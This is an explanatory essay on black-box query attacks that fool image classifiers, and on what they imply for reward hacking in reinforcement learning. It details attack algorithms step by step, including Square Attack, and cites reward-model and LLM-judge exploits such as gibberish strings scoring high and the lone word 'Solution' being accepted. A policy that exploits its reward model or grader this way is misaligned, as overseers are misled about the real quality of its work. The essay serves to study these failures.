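# Black-box query attacks and whether a scalar reward is enough to find adversarial inputs

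## Finding a model's mistakes from its outputs alone

An adversarial input is an input that someone has chosen so that a machine-learning model misjudges it. In the best-known example, an image classifier, a model that takes in the pixels of a picture and outputs a label, correctly labels a photograph of a panda. An attacker then adds faint noise to the photograph. A person still sees a panda, but the classifier now outputs a different label. Adam Gleave, a researcher interviewed on the podcast AXRP (2020), said that most work on such attacks assumes this setting, in which slightly changing an existing input drastically changes the classifier's accuracy. Szegedy and colleagues first described the effect in 2013. Ten years later, the research nonprofit FAR.AI wrote in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) that the best image classifiers were still vulnerable,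 despite intense work on defenses.

Models that grade text make the same kind of mistake. A reward model is trained to score another model's outputs as a stand-in for human judgment. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) tested one that had ranked first on a public benchmark for reward models. For the question "What is the absolute worst thing about being a graduate student?", it scored an answer from OpenAI's GPT-5 at +28.75 and a string of punctuation, repeated control symbols and word fragments from several languages at +36.50. An attacker has to search for such a string, because random strings of tokens (the word pieces from which language models build text) averaged −3.42 over 100 prompts, while GPT-5's answers averaged +17.48.

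The way a reward model is trained helps explain the failure. People compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Training then adjusts the model R so that the preferred answer y₁ scores above the rejected answer y₂, by minimizing the average of −log σ(R(x, y₁) − R(x, y₂)), where x is the prompt and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Under this formula, the 7.75-point gap in the graduate-student example implies odds of about 2,300 to 1 that a person would prefer the gibberish, though no annotator ever expressed that preference. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) points out that the human comparisons are limited in number and do not cover everything a model might write, so the reward model has to extrapolate when it scores unfamiliar text.

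The same researchers define a text equivalent of a mislabeled image. An attack on a reward model succeeds when it produces two answers to one prompt such that the reward model ranks the first higher but a "gold" reward, the score that human values would assign, ranks it lower. Nobody has the full gold reward, so in practice a panel of people or a stronger language model approximates it. In synthetic experiments, a second reward model is used instead.

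### What a gradient gives an attacker

An image classifier takes a list of numbers as input. A color image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 of them, each between 0 and 1. The classifier computes a probability for every label and outputs the most probable one. *HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) expresses the attacker's aim as a single quantity, S. For an untargeted attack, which seeks any wrong label, S is the largest probability among the other labels minus the probability of the original label. For a targeted attack, which seeks one particular wrong label, S is that label's probability minus the largest probability among the rest. Either attack succeeds when S is above zero.

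The gradient of S with respect to the input is a list of 150,528 slopes, one for each number in the picture. If raising one pixel's red value by 0.01 raises S by 0.0002, the slope there is 0.02. Suppose the slopes average 0.001 in size, and the attacker may move each number by 1/255, a single step on the usual 256-level brightness scale. One such step changes S by about four millionths. But an attacker who knows the sign of every slope can move all the numbers in the helpful direction at once. If the slopes stay roughly constant over that distance, the steps add up to a change of about 0.59, on a scale that runs from −1 to 1. With random signs, the changes would mostly cancel out. The gradient is therefore useful because it shows which way to move each number, so that many tiny effects add up.

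Someone who has the model's weights can compute all the slopes in one backward pass through the network, which takes only a small multiple of the computation needed to run it once. An attack that uses these slopes is a white-box attack. It usually works by repeatedly moving the picture a step along the gradient, then pulling it back if it has strayed too far from the original. FAR.AI's *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* notes in a footnote that most of these methods are relatively simple optimization problems, "although they do require access to gradients through the networks."

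The perturbation budget is the largest change the attacker may make to an input. Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026) explain in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* that the change should leave the true label as it was. If an attacker repaints a picture into a gibbon, a classifier that labels it "gibbon" is correct. Three norms, or ways of measuring the change, are common. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single number in the input, the ℓ2 norm is the straight-line distance between the original and the altered input, and the ℓ0 norm is how many numbers differ. A budget that is very small in one norm can allow a large change in another. MIT Technology Review's *Reinforcement-learning AIs are vulnerable to a new kind of attack* reports that in 2017 Sandy Huang and colleagues caused a system that played the video game Pong to lose reliably by adding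 one rogue pixel to the frames it received.

### Three levels of access

Most people who might attack a deployed model don't have its weights, but they can send it inputs and read its outputs. Each input sent and output returned counts as one query. Chen and colleagues sort attacks by how much of the model the attacker has access to, which varies widely. The last column of the table uses invented numbers for the panda picture.

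| Access | What the attacker gets for one input | Name of the attack | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | The scores, and their slopes with respect to every number in the input | White-box | panda 0.70, gibbon 0.20, …, and 150,528 slopes |
| Score | The model's numerical scores or probabilities | Score-based | panda 0.70, gibbon 0.20, … |
| Label | The predicted label alone | Decision-based | panda |

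Score-based and decision-based attacks are both black-box attacks, although FAR.AI's essay uses "black box" only for an attacker who has just general knowledge of the target, and calls query access "gray box". With scores alone, the attacker has to optimize a function using its values but not its gradient, which is called zeroth-order optimization. Labels alone are harder to work with, because almost every small change to the panda picture returns the same label, "panda", which doesn't show whether the change helped.

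These attacks are limited by how many queries they can make. Javeri and colleagues set fixed limits on both the number of queries and the size of the perturbation, and they count an attack as failed if it runs out of queries. Real services also impose limits. When Chen and colleagues wrote, Google's image-recognition service accepted 1,800 requests a minute, so a hundred thousand queries would take just under an hour. They add that a provider may treat a burst of nearly identical queries as fraud.

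An attacker without access to a model's weights can also run a white-box attack on a substitute model and hope that the result fools the target too. These transfer attacks are important for security, but they are less useful for judging what outputs alone can reveal, because they still use gradients from the substitute model.

### A policy and its reward

Reinforcement learning trains a model, called the policy, by scoring its attempts at a task. Given a situation, such as a position in a game or a question from a user, the policy computes probabilities for what to do next, and the computer samples from them. A rollout is one complete attempt, from the start until a reward arrives, and the reward is a single number. Over many thousands of rollouts, the training program uses an estimate called a policy gradient to change the policy's weights so that outputs with better rewards become more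 likely and outputs with worse ones less likely. The policy need not receive the reward as an input.

Rewards, like query results, differ in how much information they carry. The reward model in the graduate-student example gives a graded score. Other systems ask a language model whether an answer agrees with a reference solution and turn its yes or no into a reward of 1 or 0, which is closer to a bare label. These graders also have adversarial inputs. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, submitted the single word "Solution" as the whole answer to questions from many subjects. The open model Qwen2.5-72B accepted it as correct 69% of the time, and Anthropic's Claude 4 accepted it less than 1% of the time.

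A policy's weights affect the reward in two steps, and the trainer can usually differentiate only the first. The weights determine the probability of each output, and the trainer has the policy, so they can compute the gradients of this step exactly. The output then determines the reward. If the reward comes from a game, a suite of software tests or a person, the trainer can't differentiate this second step. Even if the reward comes from a neural network on the trainer's own machines, text consists of discrete tokens, so gradients can't pass back through the sampling step. Images are an exception because pixel values vary smoothly, so a trainer who has both an image generator and the model that scores its images can differentiate through both. A commenter on FAR.AI's essay remarked that reinforcement learning was a natural fit for the early work on learning from human preferences, where the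 environment was complex and non-differentiable, but that it has always seemed a stranger choice for fine-tuning language models. It remains a common choice, and a trainer who uses it learns about the reward as a score-based attacker learns about a classifier, by submitting outputs and receiving scores.

In this comparison, the reward model takes the place of the classifier, and the policy's output takes the place of the altered image. An adversarial input is then a bad output that gets a high reward. A policy that learns to produce such outputs is reward hacking, which means earning high reward in a way the designers did not intend. Unlike the image attack, this one has no perturbation budget, because there is no original answer that the policy's answer must resemble. The closest equivalent is the KL penalty, a training term that penalizes the policy for moving its output distribution away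 from that of a reference model. In the standard setup that Bukharin and colleagues describe, the policy maximizes its average reward minus β times the KL divergence between the two distributions, where β sets the strength of the penalty. Because the penalty applies to the distribution as a whole, it does not forbid any particular answer.

### Edge instantiation and the missing gradient

A policy can drift toward bad outputs with high scores even when nobody is attacking it. One explanation is edge instantiation, in which an optimizer satisfies a stated goal in an extreme form that nobody wanted, because that form gets the highest score. The article *Edge Instantiation* illustrates this with an exchange between two writers on AI. Bill Hibbard suggested giving AI systems the goal of making humans smile, which they could learn from pictures of smiling people. Eliezer Yudkowsky replied that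 such a system would fill the reachable universe with tiny molecular smiley faces. The score in his reply counts faces and ignores their size, so it is highest when each face is as small as physics allows, which leaves room for the most faces. The article credits the computer scientist Stuart Russell with the general point that maximizing some features of a solution tends to push the unconstrained features to extreme values. On this view, strange results are concentrated among the highest scores, and vague wording of the goal is not what causes them.

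The obvious fixes tend to create a new version of the problem. In the article's second example, someone tells a machine to fill a cauldron, and it floods the building because more water scores higher. If they forbid it to move more than 50 kilograms of material, it builds other machines to carry the water. If they cap the score at 1, which four buckets earn, it still has a reason to keep pouring, because extra water raises the probability of a full cauldron from 99.9% to 99.99%.

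The argument so far concerns where the maximum lies, but a given training method may not get near it. The article itself allows that a weaker agent may be able to find only normal-looking strategies. FAR.AI's essay makes a similar distinction when it applies the worry to training. For a policy that learns from a reward model, it rates the incentive to exploit that model as high, since doing so is part of what training rewards, and the ability to exploit it as medium. The incentive is hard to dispute, but there is a reassuring argument about the ability.

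The argument is that training will not lead policies to the adversarial inputs of their reward models, however many there are, and that the most extreme scores will stay out of reach. Attackers find adversarial inputs by following the gradient of the model they attack, but a policy in training gets only one number per rollout. The arithmetic of the panda picture makes the conclusion plausible, because small changes cancel when they are chosen without the signs of the slopes. Random strings of tokens also get low scores from a reward model. *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, a post from the AI company Conjecture, draws a distinction that lends some further support. A direct optimizer, such as a chess program that searches through moves, looks for the highest-scoring option each time it acts. Policy-gradient methods use the reward only to update a policy, which afterwards acts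 from what it has learned, and their gradient estimates are often very noisy.

The second premise describes most current training accurately, but the first is weaker than it looks. White-box attacks show that a gradient is enough to find adversarial inputs, while the argument depends on the gradient being necessary. Query attacks test this because the attacker sees only a score or a label. If they fail, or need an absurd number of queries, the argument becomes much more reassuring. If they succeed with few queries, it loses its main support, though a policy would still be more constrained than the attacker. A query attacker can use all its queries on one picture and choose each one freely. A policy can submit only outputs it is already somewhat likely to produce, and training must turn the resulting scores into weights that work for every prompt.

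## Estimating a gradient from scores, and what high dimension costs

An attacker who sees a model's scores but not its gradient can estimate the gradient by changing the input slightly and recording how the score changes. To find the slope of S with respect to one number in the picture, the attacker raises that number by a small amount h and queries the model, then lowers it by h and queries again. The estimated slope is

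[S(x + h·eᵢ) − S(x − h·eᵢ)] / 2h,

where x is the picture and eᵢ is the change that adds 1 to its i-th number and leaves the others alone. This estimate is a finite difference. Its error shrinks with the square of h, so a smaller h is better until the two scores become too close to tell apart. If the slope is 0.001 and h is 0.0001, they differ by two ten-millionths, which disappears if a service rounds its probabilities to two decimals.

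The number of queries is a bigger problem. A color picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and estimating the slope for each takes two queries, so the full gradient takes 301,056. At the 1,800 requests a minute that Google's service once accepted, a single step of the attack would take nearly three hours. A white-box attacker gets the same information from one backward pass. An attacker who queries the original picture once and then only raises each value, without also lowering it, needs 150,529 queries, but the estimate is less accurate.

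### One pixel at a time

*ZOO* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) was the first attack on deep networks to use finite differences. Its hardest target was Inception-v3, an image classifier whose input is 299 by 299 pixels, or 268,203 numbers. Estimating one full gradient would have taken 536,406 queries, so each iteration instead picks 128 of those numbers at random, estimates their slopes and updates only them. The attack uses the logarithms of the probabilities, because a well-trained classifier often gives nearly all the probability to one label, and the logarithm makes changes in the small probabilities visible. It also adds the squared ℓ2 size of the change to the quantity it minimizes, to keep the altered picture close to the original.

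For large pictures, the attack also reduces the number of unknowns. It creates its noise on a grid of 32 by 32 pixels, which has 3,072 numbers, and enlarges the result to full size before adding it to the picture.

On CIFAR-10's small pictures, the untargeted attack succeeded every time, with an average ℓ2 change of 0.20, compared with 0.18 for a strong white-box attack. On 150 pictures for Inception-v3, it succeeded 88.9% of the time with an average change of 1.20, while the white-box attack always succeeded with an average change of 0.37. Each attack could estimate up to 192,000 slopes, which takes 384,000 queries at two per slope. A targeted attack was harder. Chen, Zhang and colleagues took a picture of a bagel on which the untargeted attack had failed and tried to get it labeled "grand piano", to which the classifier gave a probability of 0.0006%. The attack succeeded at iteration 15,227,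 after about 3.9 million queries. These results show that an attacker can do without the gradient, but the queries would cost a noticeable amount on a paid image service.

### Random directions and the NES attack

The next improvement was to change every number in the picture at once, in a random direction. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, did this with natural evolution strategies (NES), a general method for optimizing a function without derivatives. NES works with a blurred version of the score, its average over many noisy copies of the picture:

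S_σ(x) = E[S(x + σδ)].

Here δ is a list of d independent random numbers from the standard normal distribution, d is how many numbers the picture contains, and σ sets the strength of the noise. The attacker doesn't know the formula for S, but does know the formula for the noise, and that is enough to differentiate the average. Write p(z) for the probability density of the noisy copy z = x + σδ. When x moves a little, S(z) stays the same for each z, and only p(z) changes. The gradient of the average is therefore the integral of S(z)∇p(z), and since ∇p = p∇log p, it is also the average of S(z)∇log p(z). For normal noise, ∇log p(z) equals δ/σ, which gives

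∇S_σ(x) = (1/σ) E[S(x + σδ) δ].

In words, the attacker weights each random change by the score it produced and averages the results. (The policy gradient rests on the same identity, which a later section explains.) With n queries, the estimate is

ĝ = (1/σn) Σ S(x + σδᵢ) δᵢ.

In this form the estimate is right on average but extremely noisy. For small σ, the score S(x + σδ) is close to S(x) + σ(g·δ), where g is the true gradient and g·δ is the slope along δ. Substituting this into the formula gives a useful term, (g·δ)δ, which averages to g, and a second term, (S(x)/σ)δ, which averages to zero but can be enormous. In the panda example S is 0.20 − 0.70 = −0.50, and Ilyas and colleagues used σ = 0.001, so the second term multiplies every random number in δ by −500. If every component of g has a size of 0.001, the useful term multiplies them by a factor of about 0.39 in size. Averaging the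 second term down to the size of the useful one would take more than a million times as many samples.

Paired samples, also called antithetic samples, remove the problem. For every random change δ, the attacker also queries the opposite change −δ. With m pairs, the estimate becomes

ĝ = (1/2mσ) Σ [S(x + σδᵢ) − S(x − σδᵢ)] δᵢ.

The large term S(x) appears in both scores and cancels out, leaving another finite difference, taken along a random direction instead of along one pixel value.

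The NES attack makes 50 queries, or 25 pairs, for each gradient estimate. It then moves every pixel value by a fixed step according to the sign of its estimated slope, keeping each value within 0.05 of the original. Ilyas and colleagues ran the attack against Inception-v3 on 1,000 random test images, each with a random target label, and it succeeded on 99.2% of them with a median of 11,550 queries. At the time, the image-recognition company Clarifai charged from $2.40 per 1,000 queries, so an attack of median length would have cost about $28.

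In a second test, the attack also worked when the attacker saw only the top label and its probability. In this setting, the attack has to start from a picture that already has the target label and move it toward the original while keeping the target label on top. It succeeded 93.6% of the time, with a median of 49,624 queries. With the same approach and a looser limit of 0.1 on the change to each number, Ilyas and colleagues got Google's commercial image service to label a photograph of skiers "dog". The service returned uncalibrated confidence scores for a varying number of labels and published no full list of its labels.

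### The cost of dimension for a linear classifier

The NES attack works with very poor gradient estimates. A linear classifier shows how poor they are, and why they are good enough. For a linear classifier, S(x) = w·x + b, so the gradient is the same list of slopes, w, at every picture, and the boundary where S = 0 is flat. Suppose that S is negative at the original picture. Moving a distance t along w raises S by t‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the length of w, so the boundary lies at a distance

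r = |S(x)| / ‖w‖.

No smaller ℓ2 change can succeed, and a white-box attacker can compute this one immediately.

An attacker who has only queries can probe N directions u₁, …, u_N, each of length 1, at right angles to one another and oriented at random. Each finite difference gives w·uᵢ, the part of the gradient that lies along uᵢ. The attacker's best estimate adds these parts together:

p = Σ (w·uᵢ) uᵢ.

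If the attacker probed all d directions, p would equal w, and by Pythagoras the squares of the d parts would add up to ‖w‖². Because the directions are random, each part contributes ‖w‖²/d on average. N probes therefore recover a fraction N/d of the squared length, and p is about √(N/d) times as long as w. Since p is the projection of w onto the probed directions, the ratio of their lengths is also the cosine of the angle between them:

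cos(p, w) ≈ √(N/d).

A move of length t along p raises S by t‖w‖ times this cosine. To reach the boundary, the attacker must therefore move a distance of about

r√(d/N).

The table shows this for d = 150,528. The last column gives the typical (root-mean-square) change to each number in the picture, in steps of the 256-level brightness scale. It uses r = 0.37, the average change that the white-box attack on Inception-v3 needed in the comparison with ZOO.

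| Probes | Cosine with the true gradient | Smallest successful ℓ2 change | Typical change per number if r = 0.37 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.003 | 388r | 94 steps |
| 100 | 0.03 | 39r | 9 steps |
| 1,000 | 0.08 | 12r | 3 steps |
| 10,000 | 0.26 | 4r | 1 step |
| 150,528 | 1 | r | ¼ step |

A single random direction is almost useless to an attacker, which is why classifiers tolerate random noise so well. But the attacker needs far less than the full gradient. With 1,000 probes, less than 1% of the number needed for a full gradient, the required change is 12 times the minimum. At this value of r, that is still only about three brightness steps per number.

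Before these attacks existed, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) proved a result of this kind in *Robustness of classifiers*, for an attacker who may move only within a random m-dimensional part of the input space. For linear classifiers, the change needed is about √(d/m) times r with high probability, and the approximation is tight once m reaches a few hundred. If m is 1% of d, the factor is 10. The result extends to curved boundaries if the curvature is low. With d = 150,528 and m = 1,000, the boundary must bend no more sharply than a sphere with a radius of about 750r. Real networks are not guaranteed to satisfy this condition, but Fawzi and colleagues report that the formula gave very accurate estimates for the state-of-the-art networks they tested.

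Turning the formula around gives the number of probes. If the perturbation budget allows an ℓ2 change of size B, the attack needs r√(d/N) ≤ B, or

N ≥ d(r/B)².

If r is half the budget, the attacker needs about 37,600 probes for a 224-by-224 picture. If r is a tenth of the budget, 1,505 are enough, and if it is a hundredth, 15 are enough. A model with a very small r is easy to attack, because the attack can succeed even when nearly all of the change is in directions that do nothing. *BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023), which compared 29 query attacks and 30 transfer attacks, found that in practice, too, pictures far from the decision boundary took more queries to attack, across several kinds of query attack.

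Spreading the change of size r√(d/N) in the table's last column over d numbers typically changes each by r/√N, which does not depend on d. If viewers judge a change by how much each pixel changes, a larger picture allows a larger total change, which exactly offsets the effect of the extra dimensions. In that case, high dimension protects a classifier only if r is already large.

The same formula describes the NES attack. With 25 pairs in 268,203 dimensions, the estimated gradient has a cosine of about 0.01 with the true one, so each step is nearly at right angles to the true gradient. But the median attack takes 231 steps, and their components along the true gradient add up while the rest partly cancel because they point in unrelated directions. If the gradient stayed constant, all 5,775 pairs together would give a cosine of about 0.15.

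Probing N random directions recovers, on average, the same share of the gradient's squared length as probing N randomly chosen pixel values, namely N/d. Random directions help when the budget limits each pixel value separately, as the ℓ∞ norm does. Suppose all slopes have the same size and the attacker makes 0.01d probes. Probing pixel values one by one and changing only those achieves 1% of the change in S that the full gradient would give. Probing random directions and changing every pixel value by the sign of its estimated slope achieves about 8%, because the signs are right slightly more often than chance and the small gains add up over the whole picture.

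Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry (2018), in *Prior Convictions*, measured how much of the gradient an attack needs. They ran a one-step white-box attack on 1,000 images, changing each pixel value by at most 0.05. They kept the gradient's correct sign for a random 20% of the values and chose the other signs at random, so about 60% of the signs were correct, compared with 50% by chance. The classifier still misclassified more than 60% of the images.

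### Bandits and what the attacker knows in advance

The √(N/d) formula assumes that the attacker knows nothing about the gradient's direction before the first query. *Prior Convictions* argues that NES is essentially the best possible method under this assumption. N probes give N linear equations for d unknown slopes, and the standard solution is least squares, which picks the shortest gradient consistent with the query results. This is the projection p from the linear example, and the paper proves that the NES estimate is close to it. The proved bound is loose at realistic sizes. With 300,000 dimensions and 100 queries, it allows a gap of 1.25‖g‖², although the gap can never exceed ‖g‖². The equivalence is still plausible because random directions in a space that large are almost perpendicular to one another, and for perpendicular directions the two methods give the same answer up to scale.

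To do better, an attacker has to know something about the gradient in advance, which is easy for images. Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry found that the gradients at successive steps of an attack have a cosine similarity of about 0.9, so the last estimate is a good starting point for the next. They also found that neighboring pixels tend to have similar gradients, so an attacker can treat each 6-by-6 tile of pixels as a single unknown per color. This reduces the number of unknowns from 268,203 to about 7,500.

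Their attack, Bandits, uses both facts. It is named after bandit problems, in which a player learns only the loss of the action just taken. The attack keeps a running guess v of the gradient. In each round, it adds a small random change to v and subtracts the same change from v to get two candidate directions. It then queries the picture shifted a little along each candidate. The difference between the two scores shows which candidate agrees better with the true gradient, and the attack adjusts v toward that candidate. It then moves the picture a step along v and carries v over to the next round, so later rounds still use information from earlier queries.

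With a limit of 10,000 queries per picture, the untargeted ℓ∞ version of NES failed on 22.2% of 10,000 pictures for Inception-v3 and averaged 1,735 queries when it succeeded. Carrying v over between steps reduced the failures to 11.6%, and adding the tiles reduced them to 4.6%, with an average of 1,117 queries. That average understates the improvement because it includes difficult pictures on which NES failed. On the pictures where NES succeeded, Bandits averaged 703 queries. Bandits did worse than NES under an ℓ2 budget on another network, VGG16, failing on 17.2% of pictures compared with 11.6%, although the researchers had tuned their settings only for Inception-v3. These figures aren't comparable with the earlier NES attack's median of 11,550 queries, because that attack had to reach one particular label.

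Neighboring slopes are similar, which also helps explain why ZOO could work on a coarse grid. A random 3,072-dimensional subspace of Inception's input space would contain about 1% of the gradient's squared length, so by the linear formula the smallest successful change would be about 9 times r. In the experiment, ZOO's average change was 3.2 times that of the white-box attack, which by the same formula corresponds to a grid that contains about a tenth of the gradient's squared length. The comparison is rough because ZOO's average leaves out the pictures on which the attack failed.

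Query counts have continued to fall. Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh (2026), in *Random Logit Scaling*, write that powerful score-based attacks now need only dozens of queries. One of them, Square Attack, described in the next section, doesn't estimate a gradient. Zheng and colleagues found that score-based attacks use queries and perturbation budget more efficiently when they also draw on a substitute model. Attacks that do this are, like transfer attacks, weaker evidence about what scores alone reveal. In the same comparison, two newer designs, ConvNeXt-T and ViT-B/16, resisted query attacks better than ResNet-50 and VGG-19, and Zheng and colleagues connect this to smoother decision boundaries.

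### General guarantees for zeroth-order optimization

The linear example concerns a single boundary. Optimization theory gives bounds on how many queries it takes to bring any function of a given class within ε of its lowest possible value. (An attacker who wants to raise S can minimize −S.) The classic result is that working without the gradient multiplies the number of queries by a factor of d. Nesterov (2011), in *Random gradient-free minimization of convex functions*, proved that methods that probe along normally distributed random directions usually need at most d times as many iterations as standard gradient methods. His theorem covers convex functions, which are bowl-shaped, meaning that a straight line between two points on the graph never passes below the graph.

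Duchi, Jordan and colleagues (2013), in *Optimal rates for zero-order convex optimization*, sharpened the result and proved that it is close to the best possible. Their method makes two queries per step and uses the estimate

[F(θ + uZ; X) − F(θ; X)] Z / u,

where θ is the current point, Z is a random direction, u is a small step, and X is whatever randomness affects the function's value. After k steps, the average error is at most about 2RG√(d/k). With true gradients, it is proportional to RG/√k. The constant R measures the size of the region being searched, and G the typical size of the gradient. The error is larger by a factor of √d, and since it falls only with the square root of k, reaching the same accuracy takes d times as many steps. This agrees with the geometry of the linear example, where one random probe captures on average 1/d of the gradient's squared length.

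The theorem requires that the function be convex, that the region be convex and bounded, and that the gradients have bounded average size and change smoothly from point to point. Duchi and colleagues relax the smoothness condition with a more complicated estimator, whose guarantee is weaker by at most a logarithmic factor. The two queries in a pair must also share X. Any noise in the score must therefore be identical in both values, so that it cancels as S(x) does in the paired NES estimate.

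Estimating the gradient is much harder when each query returns one value with its own fresh noise, because subtracting two values doesn't cancel the noise, and dividing by a small step u magnifies it. A larger step reduces the noise but blurs the function. Ye and Chang (2025), in *Can a One-Point Feedback Zeroth-order Algorithm Achieve Linear Dimension Dependent Sample Complexity?*, studied a method that makes one query per step and subtracts the value from the previous step, so that consecutive queries act as an approximate pair. They proved that, when the values are exact, the method needs about d/ε² queries for convex functions with bounded slope, which matches the best two-query methods. This settled the open question of whether one query per step could achieve linear dependence on d, as the best earlier bound grew with d².

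With noise of variance σ₀² in each value, their bound on the number of queries for the same class of functions is d²σ₀²/ε⁴. Halving the permitted error ε multiplies the number of queries by 16, compared with 4 when the values are exact. They recovered a linear dependence on d for noisy values only in least-squares problems, under mild extra conditions. An attacker querying an ordinary classifier gets exact values, because the same picture gets the same scores every time. Some defenders add noise to the outputs so that the attacker needs more queries, and a later section examines how well this works.

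The convex guarantees do not apply to these attacks, because a neural network's score is not a convex function of the pixels. For smooth functions that are not convex, Nesterov and Vladimir Spokoiny proved in 2017 that about d/ε² queries lead to a point where the gradient's length is at most ε, but such a point does not have to be adversarial. An attacker also does not need to reach the optimum, because the attack succeeds as soon as S rises above zero. If a black-box attack needed 268,203 queries for each step of a white-box attack, matching ten steps would take more than two million queries. The NES attack needed a median of 11,550 for the harder, targeted version of the task.

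Yue, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Zeroth-order Optimization with Weak Dimension Dependency*, start from this mismatch and note that hundreds of steps are enough to find an adversarial image. A step along an estimated gradient has a useful part and a large random part at right angles to it. The random part does harm only if the function curves in that direction, because moving in a flat direction leaves the function's value unchanged. They therefore propose replacing the number of dimensions, d, with an effective dimension, the sum of the function's curvatures over d perpendicular directions. (Formally, these are the singular values of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, raised to a power that depends on the algorithm.) If the strongest curvature is 1, the next is 1/4, then 1/9 and so on, the sum stays below 1.65 however many dimensions there are, whereas the older bounds in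 effect assume full curvature in all 150,528.

The proof for Nesterov's original algorithm covers convex quadratic functions. In linear regression with data scaled to a fixed length, the bound does not depend on the dimension. For other convex functions, Yue and colleagues need a new algorithm and a further assumption, that the curvature changes smoothly. Their bound then has two terms, one proportional to the effective dimension divided by ε^(1/2) and the other to d divided by ε^(2/7). They emphasize the first term because it dominates as ε goes to zero. But if the effective dimension is a tenth of d, and constants and logarithms are ignored, the first term is larger only when ε is below about 0.00002, so at the modest accuracy an attacker needs, the bound still grows with d.

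Low curvature also doesn't prevent the larger perturbations seen in the linear example. A linear classifier has no curvature, so its effective dimension is zero, yet the smallest successful ℓ2 change still grows by a factor of √(d/N), because moving perpendicular to the gradient uses up the perturbation budget without changing the score.

Sparsity can reduce the number of queries needed. *Zeroth-Order Hard-Thresholding* (de Vazelhes, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) studies problems whose solution may have at most k nonzero entries, such as an attack that may alter only k numbers in a picture. After each step, its method keeps the k largest entries and sets the others to zero, which discards most of the sideways movement. The number of queries then depends on k and not on d. The guarantee assumes that the function is smooth and curves upward along every sparse direction, and it leaves some residual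 error. An earlier result shows that no method can avoid a linear dependence on d for all smooth, strongly curved convex functions over a convex region. That result does not apply here because the set of sparse changes is not convex.

If only s of the gradient's d entries are nonzero, one method needs a number of queries proportional to s·log d. That assumption does not seem to hold for images. *Prior Convictions* examined the gradients of Inception-v3 on 5,000 images, in the original pixels and in two other standard representations, and found no significant sparsity. Image attacks have instead saved queries by using the similarity between slopes at neighboring pixels and between successive gradients.

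## Random search that keeps whatever helps

The attacks described so far use most of their queries to estimate a gradient, which they need only to choose the next change to the picture. Random search, which Rastrigin introduced in 1963 as a general optimization method, skips the estimate. The attacker makes a random change to the picture and queries the model with the result. The attacker keeps the change if S has risen, and otherwise discards it and tries another.

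This attacker uses each score only to see whether it beats the best one so far. The linear classifier from the previous section shows how little that costs. Suppose the attacker tries N random directions u₁, …, u_N at right angles to one another, and for each keeps either uᵢ or −uᵢ, whichever raises S, always with the same step length. The total change then points along

s = Σ sign(w·uᵢ) uᵢ.

The length of s is √N. Each direction adds |w·uᵢ| to w·s, and for random directions this averages about 0.8‖w‖/√d, so

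cos(s, w) ≈ 0.8√(N/d).

An attacker who measured every slope exactly would get √(N/d). One who ignores the sizes of the slopes must therefore move about 25% farther to reach the boundary, or try about 57% more directions to reach it at the same distance.

Guo, Gardner and colleagues (2019) proposed SimBA, an attack close to this procedure, in *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks*. SimBA draws directions without repetition from a fixed set of perpendicular ones. For each direction, it first adds a step and keeps it if the probability of the correct label falls. If not, it tries subtracting the step, and if that fails too, it moves to the next direction. This takes 1.4 to 1.5 queries per update on average. Because the steps are perpendicular, T kept steps of length 0.2 produce an ℓ2 change of exactly 0.2√T, which reaches 5 after 625 steps.

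The attacker still has to choose the set of directions. Guo and colleagues tried single pixel values and low-frequency cosine waves, which brighten and darken the picture in broad, smooth bands. On a ResNet-50 classifier, 98% of the wave directions lowered the correct label's probability when added or subtracted, compared with 73% of the pixel directions. The median untargeted attack took 582 queries with waves and 944 with pixels. The median targeted attack took 4,854 with waves and 7,038 with pixels, but restricting the search to low-frequency waves made it fail on about 2.5% of the pictures even after 60,000 queries, while the pixel version succeeded on all of them.

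### Square Attack step by step

Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, use random search with much larger proposals. In their main version, the attacker may change each number in the picture by at most 0.05, or about 13 brightness steps. The attack works as follows:

1. The attacker covers the picture with vertical stripes one pixel wide. Within a stripe, the red, green and blue values each go up or down by the full 0.05, with signs chosen at random. The attacker queries the striped picture.
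2. The attacker picks a square at a random position and one of eight colors for it, again by moving red, green and blue up or down by the full 0.05. Inside the square, this color replaces the earlier change.
3. The attacker queries the new picture. If S has risen, the square stays. If not, the attacker restores what was there before.
4. The attacker repeats steps 2 and 3 with squares that shrink on a fixed schedule, and stops as soon as the label changes.

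In a 224-by-224-pixel image, the first squares are each 50 pixels wide and cover 5% of the area. With a limit of 10,000 queries, the area of each new square halves after 10, 50, 200, 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000 queries, so the last squares are 3 pixels wide.

Every Square Attack candidate uses almost the whole perturbation budget, whereas SimBA builds up its change in small steps. Square Attack can also overwrite an early mistake, while SimBA never revisits a direction. Andriushchenko and colleagues found that SimBA's success rate stops rising once its changes use up an ℓ2 budget.

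The table compares attacks on 1,000 ImageNet pictures. Each attack could change each number in a picture by at most 0.05 and make at most 10,000 queries per picture. Bandits is the attack from the previous section that carries its gradient estimate from one step to the next, and SignHunter estimates only the signs of the gradient. Each cell gives the failure rate, then the mean and median number of queries in successful attacks.

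| Attack | Inception-v3 | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandits | 3.4%, 957, 218 | 1.4%, 727, 136 | 2.0%, 394, 36 |
| SignHunter | 1.0%, 471, 95 | 0.1%, 129, 39 | 0.3%, 95, 43 |
| Square Attack | 0.3%, 197, 24 | 0.0%, 73, 11 | 0.0%, 31, 1 |

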